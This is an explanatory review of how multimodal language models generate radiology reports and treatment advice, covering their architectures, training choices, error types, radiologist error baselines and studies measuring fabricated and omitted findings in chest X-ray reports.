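# Reliability of multimodal large language models in medical report generation and treatment recommendation

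## Medical reports, treatment advice and the models that write them

Multimodal large language models, or vision-language models, take in images and text and write text. Developers are building medical versions to write reports on X-rays and scans and to recommend treatment. Much of the interest in report writing comes from a shortage of radiologists. *Automated radiology report generation*, by Huang, Islam and colleagues, cites Royal College of Radiologists figures showing that UK demand for CT and MRI reports rose by 11% in 2023 while the radiology workforce grew by 6.3%, and that the country was about 30% short of clinical radiologists. Rwanda had 11 radiologists for 12 million people in 2015, according to *Recent Progress in Deep Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2026). Dependable automated reports would be most useful in such places, but these places also have the fewest experts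 to check them.

### What a report contains and who acts on it

A radiologist is a doctor who interprets medical images and writes a report on them. The report usually opens with the indication, or reason for the examination, and often mentions earlier images used for comparison. The two main parts are the findings, which describe what is visible on the image, and the impression, which explains what it means for the patient and often advises on the next step. For example, "Consolidation in the right lower lobe" is a finding (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus instead of air), and "Pneumonia; repeat the X-ray in six weeks" is an impression. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* that the impression is generally harder to generate because it contains the radiologist's whole interpretation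 of the examination.

Some hospitals write reports in free text and others use fixed templates, and length varies widely. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied an emergency department in Seoul where radiologists' chest X-ray reports had a median length of five words.

The person who acts on a report is usually the doctor who requested the examination, such as an emergency physician, surgeon or GP. Brady (2016) writes in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* that in the vast majority of cases the report is the radiologist's only chance to communicate with that doctor. A correct report that the referring doctor misreads can therefore do as much harm as a wrong one. Brady also insists that a report is an opinion, reached by weighing the image against the patient's history and earlier scans. In one experiment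 he lists, five experienced radiologists read plain X-rays with a mean accuracy of 77% without clinical information and 80% with it. This modest gain is relevant to tests that give models no clinical information. Lim and colleagues, for example, gave their models only the X-ray.

### How reviewers count errors

An omission is a clinically relevant abnormality that is present on the image but missing from the report. A fabrication, which some researchers call a commission error, is a reported finding that is not present on the image. "Hallucination" is a looser term for any content that the input does not support, and its meaning varies between studies. Lim and colleagues use it only for content that nobody could learn from a single frontal X-ray, such as the patient's history or a comparison with an earlier image. They therefore count a falsely reported collapsed lung as a false positive,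 not a hallucination.

Two standard measures turn these errors into rates, one finding at a time:

- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). This is the share of patients with the abnormality whose reports mention it. Omissions lower it.
- Specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives). This is the share of patients without the abnormality whose reports correctly leave it out or rule it out. Fabrications lower it.

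The share of reported findings that are false depends on how common the abnormality is, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and that a reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The reader finds 80 effusions, misses 20, and reports fluid in 45 patients who have none. So 45 of the 125 reported effusions, more than a third, are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients have an effusion, the same reader produces 8 true reports of fluid and about 50 false ones.

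Both measures need a reference standard against which a reviewer checks the report. Lim and colleagues used a chest CT from the same day, which shows far more than an X-ray does. They counted any non-calcified nodule of 4 mm or more on the CT. Many nodules of that size are invisible on an X-ray, so low sensitivity for nodules reflects the limits of the X-ray as well as the reader's. An expert panel looking at the same image can judge the reading more fairly, but it can miss the same findings as the reader. The easiest standard to obtain is the original radiologist's report, but when the model finds something the radiologist missed, the model appears to be wrong.

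Rates of this kind count every miss equally. The American College of Radiology (ACR) developed the RADPEER scale for radiologists reviewing one another's work, and it grades misses by how excusable they are and whether they matter. A score of 1 means that the reviewer agrees with the report. In the ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, a 2 is a discrepancy over a diagnosis that a radiologist would not ordinarily be expected to make (an "understandable miss"), and a 3 is a discrepancy over one that a radiologist should make most of the time. Lim and colleagues describe a 3 as an unacceptable miss. The letter "a" means that the discrepancy is unlikely to be clinically significant and "b" that it is likely to be, so 3b is the grade that matters most for patients.

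The table breaks down a fictional report on the chest X-ray of a man with fever and cough. The reference standard is an expert panel with a same-day CT.

| Sentence in the invented report | What the panel found | Kind of error | RADPEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation in the right lower lobe. | The same | None | 1 |
| Moderate right pleural effusion. | No effusion | Fabrication | 3b |
| No pneumothorax. | Air around the left lung (a pneumothorax), plain on the X-ray | Omission | 3b |
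| Lungs otherwise clear. | A 9 mm nodule, mostly behind a rib | Omission | 2b |
| Bones intact. | An old, healed collarbone fracture, plain on the X-ray | Omission | 3a |
| Heart size normal. | Heart very slightly enlarged | Omission | 2a |
| The consolidation has grown since the last X-ray. | The patient has had no earlier X-ray | Hallucination (an invented comparison) | No natural grade |
| Impression: pneumonia with effusion. | Pneumonia and pneumothorax | Repeats the fabrication and one omission | 3b |

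A reviewer gives the whole report one score, and this report would get a 3b for the pneumothorax alone. The referring doctor is more likely to read the last row than any other, and it could lead to a drainage procedure for fluid that does not exist while the pneumothorax goes untreated.

### How often radiologists err or disagree

Radiologists make errors in roughly 3–5% of the examinations they report from day to day, according to an estimate by the radiologist Leonard Berlin that Brady cites. At 4% of a billion examinations a year, that is about 40 million errors worldwide. In studies that look back at earlier examinations, Berlin's average is about 30%. Brady prefers "discrepancy" for many of these cases, because "error" implies that there was a right answer the radiologist should have reached, and competent readers often differ. When three experienced radiologists in Massachusetts re-read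 60 abdominal and pelvic CTs without knowing who had first reported them, they had major disagreements with colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own earlier reports in 32%.

Brady estimates that 60–80% of radiologists' errors are perceptual, meaning the radiologist does not notice a visible abnormality, and that the rest are misinterpretations. In a series of 1,269 errors from a US Army medical centre, 42% were plain misses, and in another 22% the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for more. A further 6% came from uncritical reliance on an earlier report, a habit that matters a good deal when a model writes the first draft.

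*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* gives several reasons for the wide gap between 4% and 30%. Research studies contain more abnormal images than ordinary practice does, and their protocols record a wider range of findings. Some observers also think that radiologists doing routine peer review are reluctant to criticise colleagues.

A machine's draft is probably most like the provisional report that a trainee writes and a senior radiologist checks. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants found discrepancies in 14.5% of 993 urgent CT and MRI examinations, including 5.6% of all examinations where the discrepancy would have changed the patient's management. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* reports a similar overall rate of 14% in 1,250 CT scans, with 3% of cases rated RADPEER 3b.

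Lim and colleagues found a much higher figure on the same scale. Three chest radiologists rated radiologists' ordinary emergency reports without knowing who or what had written each one. Of their ratings, 13.9% were 3b and 30.3% were either 2b or 3b. The patients were ill enough to need a CT the same day, two-thirds had an abnormal X-ray, and trainees had written many of the reports. One author works for a company whose model was in the comparison, which is a reason to repeat the human baseline elsewhere.

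Scores on the scale itself vary between reviewers. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 specialists scored the same cases with RADPEER and reached a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 20 cases they could not agree that there was a discrepancy at all. The 3–5% figure therefore describes everyday practice reasonably well but is a poor pass mark for a model. A fair test would compare the model's reports with radiologists' reports on the same patients, graded by the same reviewers.

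### The models and who makes them

A vision-language model has two main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers that represent its visual features, and a language model uses those numbers and any text in the request to produce an answer word by word. In MedGemma, Google's medical model, the encoder has 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the language model has 4 billion or 27 billion. Older imaging software typically checks for a fixed list of abnormalities and flags any it detects. A vision-language model writes sentences, so it can in principle mention anything, including findings that are not in the image.

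The best-known models are OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These are general-purpose models that handle medical images among many other subjects, and users access them through the companies' own services.

Open medical models are usually smaller, and anyone can download them and run them locally, which helps hospitals that want to keep patient data on site. Lim and colleagues tested four: MedGemma, MAIRA-2 from Microsoft Research, Lingshu from Alibaba and MedVersa from Harvard. LLaVA-Med, an earlier Microsoft model, is often used for comparison. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that adds support for CT and MRI volumes and for comparing X-rays over time, and warns against deploying it without further clinical fine-tuning, meaning extra training for the task at hand. Google announced MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta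 and Golden, 2026) presents it as a base for building clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), it can consult patient records and cite the guidelines behind an answer. Evaluations published before the announcement cover earlier versions.

Med-Gemini (not to be confused with MedGemma) is a family of research models that Google made by fine-tuning Gemini on medical data. *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024) introduced it in May 2024. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), the paper behind its imaging versions, covers chest X-ray reports, 3D scans and genomic data. Google never released the models for download, so outsiders have no copy on which to repeat the published results. Google's list of health models files Med-Gemini under "legacy", marks it as proprietary and links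 only to a preprint.

Several companies have developed systems that draft reports for radiology departments. AIRead, from the Korean company Soombit.ai, writes chest X-ray reports. First Read, from Aidoc (2026), generates preliminary report text from chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*, Cognita CXR does much the same and comes from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, a large American radiology practice. First Read and Cognita CXR both hold the FDA's breakthrough device designation, which speeds up regulatory review but does not authorize sale. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes a model with a wider range, covering mammograms and plain X-rays of the chest, abdomen, spine, pelvis, bones and joints. Its maker, Harrison.ai, combines the Harrison.Rad line with an older chest X-ray product in a tool that drafts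 reports.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

A headline that a model "reads scans" may refer to any of four tasks, and success at one says little about the others.

Writing a report from an image is the hardest task to do safely, because the model has to decide on its own what to mention and nobody has looked at the image before it does.

Writing an impression from a radiologist's findings requires summary and inference. The radiologist has already examined the image, and the model may never receive it. The model can still omit a finding or draw the wrong conclusion, but without the image it cannot detect what the radiologist overlooked.

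In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image, such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" The question indicates where to look, and random guessing is right half the time on yes-or-no questions. Scoring also varies. Sellergren and colleagues decline to compare MedGemma with systems that choose from a list of answers found in the training data, because choosing from a list is a much narrower task than composing a reply.

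The right treatment depends on more than the image, including the patient's other illnesses, current drugs and wishes, and no later scan can show whether the advice was good. Researchers therefore tend to measure concordance, the share of cases in which the model's recommendation matches that of the clinicians. Scores on written medical examinations are even weaker evidence. The small version of MedGemma 2 correctly answers 82.3% of the questions on one such test, MedQA, compared with 69.1% for the previous version. This is a real gain in medical knowledge, but it does not show whether the model can find a pneumothorax.

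### Draft and autonomous reporting

The same model-written report can carry quite different risks depending on whether a radiologist checks it. In draft reporting, a radiologist checks the model's text against the image, edits it and signs it. In autonomous reporting, the text reaches the patient's record without that check. Aidoc describes First Read's output as preliminary, and Mosaic, the company behind Cognita CXR, expects licensed radiologists to review and finalise its findings, so both products are draft reporting tools.

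Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies and sorted them by the amount of human oversight. They use "autonomous generation" for any system that produces a report before a human evaluates it. By that definition, a laboratory test in which experts grade a model's reports counts as autonomous, even though no patient is affected. Such a test measures the quality of the unedited text, but not how many errors a busy radiologist would catch before signing or what would happen to patients if nobody checked the reports.

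## How a model turns an image into a report

Most medical vision-language models turn an image into text in four steps. First, software resizes the image and cuts it into small squares called patches. An image encoder then converts the patches into lists of numbers called vectors. Next, a projector maps these vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. Finally, the language model writes the report one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Errors can enter at every step, and later steps cannot restore detail lost in earlier ones.

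### From pixels to vectors

An encoder usually takes images of one fixed size. MAIRA-2 takes X-rays of 518 × 518 pixels (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024). The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists 768 × 768 for Med-Gemini and 896 × 896 for MedGemma. A chest X-ray detector is typically about 43 cm across and records pixels of 0.2 mm or less. After resizing, one pixel covers roughly 0.8 mm in MAIRA-2 and 0.5 mm in MedGemma. Resizing can erase a faint fracture line or the thin edge of a small pneumothorax, and the model will then probably omit it, however good the rest of the system is.

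MAIRA-2 divides its image into a 37 × 37 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each patch into one visual token, for a total of 1,369. MedGemma starts from a higher-resolution image but compresses it into only 256 tokens, as *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) explains. Each token covers about 56 × 56 pixels, or nearly 3 cm of chest in each direction, so a larger input does not guarantee a finer description. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this calculation for GPT-4 or GPT-4o because the company has not disclosed how their image encoders work.

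The encoder is usually a vision transformer, a network that repeatedly adjusts each patch's vector using all the others. The vector for a patch at the base of the lung can therefore reflect the shape of the diaphragm around it. Many developers train the encoder by contrastive learning, using paired images and descriptions. They adjust the encoder until each image's vector is close to that of its own description and far from those of the others. An encoder can do most of this using coarse differences, such as chest versus knee, without learning to tell a left effusion from a right one. According to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Harrison.ai addresses this by adding "hard negatives", false descriptions that read much like the true one but differ clinically, and making them harder as the encoder improves.

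### From vectors to words

The simplest projector multiplies each visual vector by one matrix, while MAIRA-2 uses a small four-layer network. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, go into the prompt next to the words, and the language model processes both together.

Information can get lost here even when the encoder has captured it. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) compares MedGemma with its encoder, MedSigLIP, on four sets of skin photographs. Both received the same list of possible diagnoses, and the encoder alone picked the name whose vector was closest to the image's. The encoder alone beat the full model on all four sets, by an average of 10 percentage points. Both did poorly on one of the sets, where the encoder scored 28% and the full model 17%.

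*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* supports the same conclusion, although it tested naming skin diseases, which is very different from writing a radiology report. A simple classifier fitted to the encoder's vectors separated six skin conditions about equally well whether the vectors came from the general-purpose Gemini Ultra or the medically trained Med-Gemini. When the models gave written answers, Gemini Ultra was right 61% of the time and Med-Gemini 73%. Medical training seems to have improved the language model's use of the vectors more than the vectors themselves.

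### Why typical wording pays

The language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the prompt and the tokens already written. If x is the image, c the rest of the prompt and y₁ to yₙ the tokens of the report, the probability of the whole report is the product of these steps:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x, c) = P(y₁ | x, c) × P(y₂ | y₁, x, c) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x, c)

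During training, developers adjust the model's parameters to make this product larger for real reports. In practice they minimise the loss, which is the sum of −log P over all the tokens. The standard loss gives every token the same weight, whether it belongs to a stock phrase or determines the diagnosis.

In an invented report of 40 tokens, 39 are routine wording and one indicates whether the patient has a pneumothorax. The model starts by giving each routine token a probability of 90% and the decisive one 5%. Raising the routine tokens to 97% cuts the loss by 2.92 (using natural logarithms), and raising the decisive token to 90% cuts it by 2.89. Learning the hospital's phrasing therefore reduces the loss about as much as finding the pneumothorax, and it does so on every report in the training set, whereas few of them contain a pneumothorax. The model can also learn much of the phrasing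 without using the image.

The training objective still favors correct findings, because the lowest possible loss requires probabilities that match what the image shows. But with limited data and training time, a model learns common phrases more easily than rare or subtle findings. In *MAIRA-1* (2023), the paper on MAIRA-2's predecessor, the generated reports that scored best were largely those on normal X-rays, where radiologists follow a standard format.

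The report also depends on how the model chooses its words. Google tested MedGemma 1.5 at a "temperature" of 0, the setting at which a model always takes the most probable token. If "no" has a probability of 60% and the wording for a small pneumothorax has 40%, the report will read "no pneumothorax" without indicating the uncertainty. At higher temperatures the model sometimes picks less probable words, which can add a true finding that it would otherwise have left out, or a false one.

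Every later token then depends on that choice. If the findings describe an effusion that isn't there, the impression is more likely to include it too, as in the invented report in the first section. Standard training does little to teach the model to recover from such errors, because the earlier tokens in training always come from a radiologist's text rather than the model's own output.

Two examples in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* suggest that some omissions arise at this last step. Med-Gemini left emphysema out of one report and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) out of another, but included each when the researchers supplied the opening words of a relevant sentence. The model may have had enough evidence from the images but produced more common wording instead. However, supplying those words makes the model more likely to report the finding even when the X-ray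 is normal, so these two examples are weak evidence.

Harrison.ai tries to correct the balance while the model writes. Its method draws on contrastive decoding. One version of contrastive decoding compares the word probabilities for the real image with those for a distorted copy, and favours words that depend on the real image. Harrison.ai has not published the details of its method.

### LLaVA-Med and training on captions

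*LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023) shows how developers first adapted this design to medicine. They started from LLaVA, a general-purpose model that connects an image encoder to a language model through a single matrix. Their training data came from a collection of 15 million figures and captions in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers.

In the first stage they trained the model to reproduce the captions of 600,000 figures. They changed only the projector, so that visual features of, say, a CT scan came to match the language model's existing medical vocabulary. In the second stage they kept the encoder frozen but trained the projector and the language model on conversations about 60,000 images (chest X-rays, CT and MRI scans, microscope slides and photographs of specimens). Both stages together took less than 15 hours on eight graphics processors.

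GPT-4 wrote the conversations without seeing the images. It received each image's caption and, in the final version, sentences from the source article that mentioned the figure, and it was told to write as if it could see the picture. This was cheap and needed no human annotators, but captions often contain facts that the picture does not show. One caption printed in the paper dates an X-ray to the second day of the patient's admission. Training on answers drawn from such text rewards a model for stating things it could not have learned from the image.

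The researchers' own evaluation had a similar weakness. They asked the model 193 questions about 50 new images, and GPT-4 graded the answers against reference answers it had written from the captions. LLaVA-Med earned 50.2% of GPT-4's score, compared with 36.1% for the original LLaVA and 23.3% for LLaVA-Med after only the first stage of training, when it had largely lost the ability to follow instructions. GPT-4 had also written the training conversations, and it did all of this without access to the images. No radiologist took part in the scoring.

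Li and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Med on three sets of visual questions. After further training on the kind of question in each set, the model answered 84%, 85% and 91% of the closed questions correctly. Without that training, the same version answered 61%, 52% and 54% correctly, not far above guessing.

LLaVA-Med was built to answer questions about images, and its training did not include writing radiology reports. When the *MAIRA-1* researchers asked it for one, the output did not resemble a real report. Li and colleagues, who developed LLaVA-Med, acknowledged that it hallucinated and reasoned poorly. Developers still train models in stages, though the stages have changed. For Harrison.Rad 1.5, Harrison.ai first trained the language model on radiology reports, then trained the encoder by contrastive learning, and finished with conversations based on real cases. The company also tried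 adding a captioning task but dropped it because it made no difference.

### Med-Gemini and the limits of its data

The models in the Med-Gemini family were trained differently. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that specialises in difficult text questions. For each examination question in the training set, the model generated one line of reasoning with web search results and one without. The researchers discarded any reasoning that led to a wrong answer, trained the model on the rest and repeated the process until the model stopped improving. In use, the model produces several answers and searches the web if they differ too much. It scored 91.1% on MedQA, but the X-ray reports come from another model, Med-Gemini-2D.

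Google fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro with three custom image encoders, one each for flat images, 3D scans and genetic data laid out as a picture. Separate encoders worked better than a shared one in early experiments, and training the encoder along with the language model worked much better than keeping Gemini's original encoder. The 3D version treats a CT scan as a video, with depth in place of time. A CT examination often contains several series of images, for example with different processing. In testing, the model received only the series with the most slices, so it could not report an abnormality visible only in another series. The radiologist who graded its reports could look at every series.

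Med-Gemini's training set contained about 7 million examples, spread very unevenly. More than 2.1 million came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports from a single American hospital, while dermatology supplied 2,047. Such imbalance most affects performance on rare conditions. Med-Gemini did much worse than a dedicated X-ray model at detecting fractures on an outside dataset where they were uncommon. It also answered "absent" in most cases when asked about three kinds of abnormality in photographs of the retina, which the researchers thought was probably due to the training mix.

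More data from ordinary practice does not necessarily solve this. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, trained MAIRA-X, a successor to MAIRA-2, on 3.1 million examinations from the Mayo Clinic. Only 8.4% of the lines and tubes in that collection were misplaced, and the model's scores for recognising them stayed comparatively low. Misplaced lines and tubes are among the errors a doctor most needs a chest X-ray to reveal. Harrison.ai shows its model rare findings more often than they occur in practice, which should help, although repeating a few cases does not provide as much variety as adding new ones.

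The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Sage-Med* (2026) finds that making a medical model larger mainly improves its handling of text and helps visual perception less. In its comparison, existing medical models also scored below general-purpose ones on 29 of the 31 public image benchmarks.

Another problem is that radiologists write their reports using earlier scans and extra views, while Med-Gemini-2D learned to produce those reports from one frontal X-ray. In one of Google's examples, the model reported an increased front-to-back diameter of the chest, which radiologists usually judge from a side view. The reviewing radiologist called this a hallucination. The training objective had rewarded this kind of sentence because it was typical of reports on overinflated lungs. Developers can remove such sentences from the training reports, as MedGemma 1.5's developers did at least in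 part, or give the model the missing images, as MAIRA-2's developers did.

### Scans, slides and earlier X-rays in MedGemma 1.5

Google deleted references to change over time from the chest X-ray reports used to pretrain MedGemma 1.5, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*. This should make invented comparisons less common, but it also removes examples of how radiologists describe change. The model therefore has to learn comparison from other material, including a dataset of sequential X-rays. Google tested this ability by giving the model two X-rays of the same patient and asking it only to label a named condition as improved, stable or worsened, rather than describe the change. It averaged 66% across five conditions, compared with 61% for the previous version.

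MedGemma 1.5 uses the same image encoder as MedGemma 1. Google froze the encoder and trained only the language model on the new material, so the system still cannot detect any difference that the encoder cannot represent. The encoder accepts only flat colour images, so software has to turn each CT or MRI volume into a series of slices.

Each slice produces 256 tokens, and Google caps the input at 85 slices, or 21,760 tokens, to limit the memory needed for training. If an examination has more, the software takes 85 at equal intervals. From a CT with 340 slices, each 1 mm thick, the model receives every fourth slice and nothing from the 3 mm in between, so a tiny nodule or a small bleed may not appear in any slice it receives. The cap applies to all the slices in an examination together, so an examination with several volumes loses more. Resizing does less harm here than with X-rays, because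 the original slices are at most 512 × 512 pixels and the software enlarges them.

Brightness needs conversion too. CT measures density in Hounsfield units, on which air is about −1,000 and water is 0, but each colour channel of the encoder has only 256 levels. Google therefore puts a different range into each channel:

| Channel | Range in Hounsfield units | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Red | −1,024 to 1,024 | Outlines of everything from air-filled lung to dense bone |
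| Green | −135 to 215 | Soft tissue |
| Blue | 0 to 80 | Brain tissue and fresh bleeding |

A difference of 8 units is a single step in the red channel and about 25 steps in the blue one, so the blue channel's narrow range preserves contrasts that the red channel's wide range would obscure. MRI has no fixed scale, so the software rescales each volume between its darkest and brightest points and copies the result into all three channels. One unusually bright spot could therefore reduce contrast everywhere else.

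Pathology slides are far too large for the model to process whole. The software picks one of three magnifications at random, divides the areas that contain tissue into patches of 896 × 896 pixels and randomly keeps at most 126 of them. If a slide yields 1,000 patches and a small tumour occupies three, there is about a two-thirds chance that the model receives none of the tumour patches. A pathologist would normally scan the whole slide at low magnification first, then zoom in on anything suspicious.

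After pretraining, Google refined the model through distillation, in which it learned to imitate the word probabilities of stronger models, including ones specialized in CT, MRI and pathology. Google also used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote answers and received a score for each. For pathology slides, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording overlaps with the pathologist's. This kind of reward again favors typical phrasing, and a report that gets one crucial word wrong can still score well.

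### Extra views and image locations in MAIRA-2

MAIRA-2 writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report from much the same material a radiologist uses. Its prompt can include the current frontal and lateral (side) views, the previous frontal X-ray and its full report, and the indication, technique and comparison sections of the current report. The technique section lists the views taken, and the comparison section records whether the radiologist consulted earlier images. Only the current frontal view is required. When a text section is missing, the prompt contains "N/A" in its place, so the model can learn what to leave out.

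Bannur and colleagues tested this by removing inputs. When they trained a version without earlier examinations or the comparison section, it still mentioned comparisons in nearly 75% of its reports, about as often as radiologists did in that dataset. A version trained with these inputs made far fewer such claims when the researchers withheld them. Similarly, a version trained without the lateral view or the technique section referred to a lateral view in around 36% of its reports, about as often as the real reports did. When both were available in training, unfounded references to a lateral view fell to 5.1%.

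These experiments are good evidence that missing inputs cause the model to invent comparisons, but weaker evidence that it compares the images. The comparison section by itself shows whether a radiologist looked at an earlier scan, and the model can repeat findings from a previous report. Bannur and colleagues suspect that MAIRA-2 takes such shortcuts from the text and does not make full use of the extra images. If so, it could copy an error from the old report into the new one.

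MAIRA-2 can also mark where findings appear on the X-ray, which its developers call grounded reporting. They added tokens for positions on a 100 × 100 grid to the language model's vocabulary. The model writes a sentence describing one finding, then the coordinates of the top-left and bottom-right corners of a box around it. A finding in two places can have two boxes, and a sentence such as "No pneumothorax" has none. About 14% of the 510,848 training examples were grounded reports.

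A box lets a radiologist check a sentence quickly, but the model generates it token by token, just like the text, and it does not show which image patches led to the finding. The model can therefore draw a box around a finding that is not there. On the two test sets, only 33% and 37% of the sentences with boxes were correct in both wording and position, judged against the reference reports.

A model's performance also depends on which hospitals supplied its training data. Sharma and colleagues found that, on Mayo Clinic X-rays, the public version of MAIRA-2 scored at least 10 percentage points below MAIRA-X on several measures of wording and clinical accuracy. MAIRA-X was trained on Mayo Clinic reports, so part of the gap may reflect familiarity with the local style. A model that a hospital installs without further training has the same disadvantage as MAIRA-2.

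## Invented, missed and misplaced findings

Errors in a model's report differ widely in what they can do to a patient. The table groups them by consequence, using invented examples.

| Error | Wording in the report | The truth | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "Right pneumothorax" | The X-ray is normal | A doctor puts a chest drain into a healthy patient |
| Omission | No mention of fluid | A large pleural effusion | The patient stays breathless while drainage waits |
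| Wrong side | "Left pneumothorax" | It is on the right | The drain goes into the healthy side |
| Wrong severity | "Small pneumothorax" | It is large | The doctor watches and waits instead of draining it |
| Wrong device position | "Feeding tube ends in the stomach" | It ends in the lung | A nurse starts the feed and it runs into the lung |
| Made-up measurement | "4 mm nodule" | It measures 12 mm | Nobody orders a follow-up scan, and a cancer grows |
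| Invented comparison | "Opacity unchanged" | There is no earlier X-ray | The doctor takes a new pneumonia for an old scar |

Errors of the same kind can differ in severity. Reporting an old scar in the wrong lung matters little, but the same mistake with a pneumothorax could be fatal. In *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) describe a scale that therefore grades severity separately from the kind of error, using five tiers of effect on care, from minor to catastrophic. They also give the example of a PET scan in which a doctor could mistake an invented spot of tracer uptake for the spread of a cancer.

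Invented findings are also easier to catch than missed ones. A radiologist who reads "right pneumothorax" in a draft can look for it and see that it isn't there, but when a draft omits a finding, there is no sentence to check.

Several of these errors often occur together. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 22 chest examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. In an exploratory review, clinicians found that the reports missed a major finding in 15 cases, invented a comparison in 8, and gave the wrong side or location in 3. In a separate review, two physicians found unsupported statements about devices or procedures in 15 of a baseline model's 22 reports, although only 3 of the patients had a support device.

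### HalluCXR: counting errors in six models

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, gave six models 856 frontal chest X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR. In three separate requests per image, they asked each model to describe all the findings, to say whether a named finding was present, and to give a differential diagnosis (a list of diseases that could explain the image). This produced 15,408 outputs. Five of the models write text: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL. The sixth, BiomedCLIP, only picks findings from a list.

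Their definition of hallucination is broad and includes omissions. Software compared each output with findings of 12 kinds that other software had extracted from the radiologist's report. An output counted as hallucinated if it added a finding that was not in the extracted set or omitted one that was. A correct finding that the radiologist had not mentioned therefore counted as a fabrication. Lim and colleagues, in the Seoul study, use the word much more narrowly, so the two studies' rates are not comparable.

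By this definition, between 61.9% (BiomedCLIP) and 82.3% (Qwen2-VL) of outputs contained a hallucination. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both came to about 71%. These averages combine three very different tasks:

| Request | Range for the five models that write text |
|---|---|
| Describe all findings | 81.7–97.2% |
| Is this finding present? | 20.8–65.0% |
| Give a differential diagnosis | 96.5–98.8% |

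The task in the first row is closest to report writing, and its result is worse than the headline range. The last row probably overstates the problem, because a differential diagnosis is supposed to name diseases that the patient may not have. The middle row makes some models look better than they are, because "yes" was the right answer to 79% of the questions. A model that always said yes would be wrong 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong 20.8% of the time and LLaVA-NeXT 20.9%, and Wang and Li found that both mostly defaulted to "yes". Wang and Li recommend narrow questions as the easiest protection against hallucination, but someone has to know what to ask, and the answers don't form a report.

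They also graded severity from 1 (no clinical impact) to 3 (wrong treatment or a missed finding). Depending on the model, 36.4% to 80.2% of outputs had at least one grade 3 error. These figures are less reliable than the overall rates, because for five of the six models the grader was itself a Gemini model. Two co-authors with training in clinical informatics checked 210 of its verdicts. They judged 38 of the outputs to be free of errors, but Gemini had flagged 34 of those 38.

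Of the 44,888 separate errors, half were fabrications and 30% were omissions. Errors of location (1,299) and severity (1,888) were much rarer, though the count excludes GPT-5.1. A model can only misplace a finding it has detected, so the low number of location errors doesn't show that the models are good at locating disease.

None of the six models was built to write radiology reports. The three open text-writing models date from 2024, and Wang and Li ran compressed versions of them. The rates are better evidence of how general-purpose models handle X-rays than of how systems such as MAIRA-2 do.

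### Errors on normal X-rays

A normal X-ray has no abnormal findings for a model to miss, so every error the software counted on the 153 normal images was a fabricated finding. BiomedCLIP fabricated findings in 7.6% of its outputs on these images. The rates for the other five models ranged from 43.4% (Qwen2-VL) to 89.1% (Gemini 3 Flash), with GPT-5.1 at 54.0%.

Wang and Li conclude that errors were most severe on normal X-rays, where 51.9% were grade 3, compared with 27.4–43.8% on abnormal images. These figures seem to be shares of errors, not of reports, so a mistake on a normal X-ray is more likely to be dangerous. But the models differ in how often their outputs contain severe errors. Gemini 3 Flash made them much more often on normal images (66.7%) than overall (43.0%), InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT made them slightly more often, and the other three made them less often. Part of the pattern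 comes from the method, because the severity scale uses a pneumothorax invented on a normal image as its example of a dangerous error, and asking for a differential diagnosis of a healthy chest invites speculation.

The finding still matters for any plan to let models clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, because the models would have to recognise normal images and write nothing alarming about them.

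### Common findings invented, rare ones missed

The models most often fabricated lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%), which were also among the most common findings in the images. They most often omitted a widened central chest outline (79.8%), fractures (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%). This pattern is expected from the training objective described in the previous section. However, only 21 images showed a pneumothorax and 18 showed a fracture, and the label-extraction software is less reliable for rare findings.

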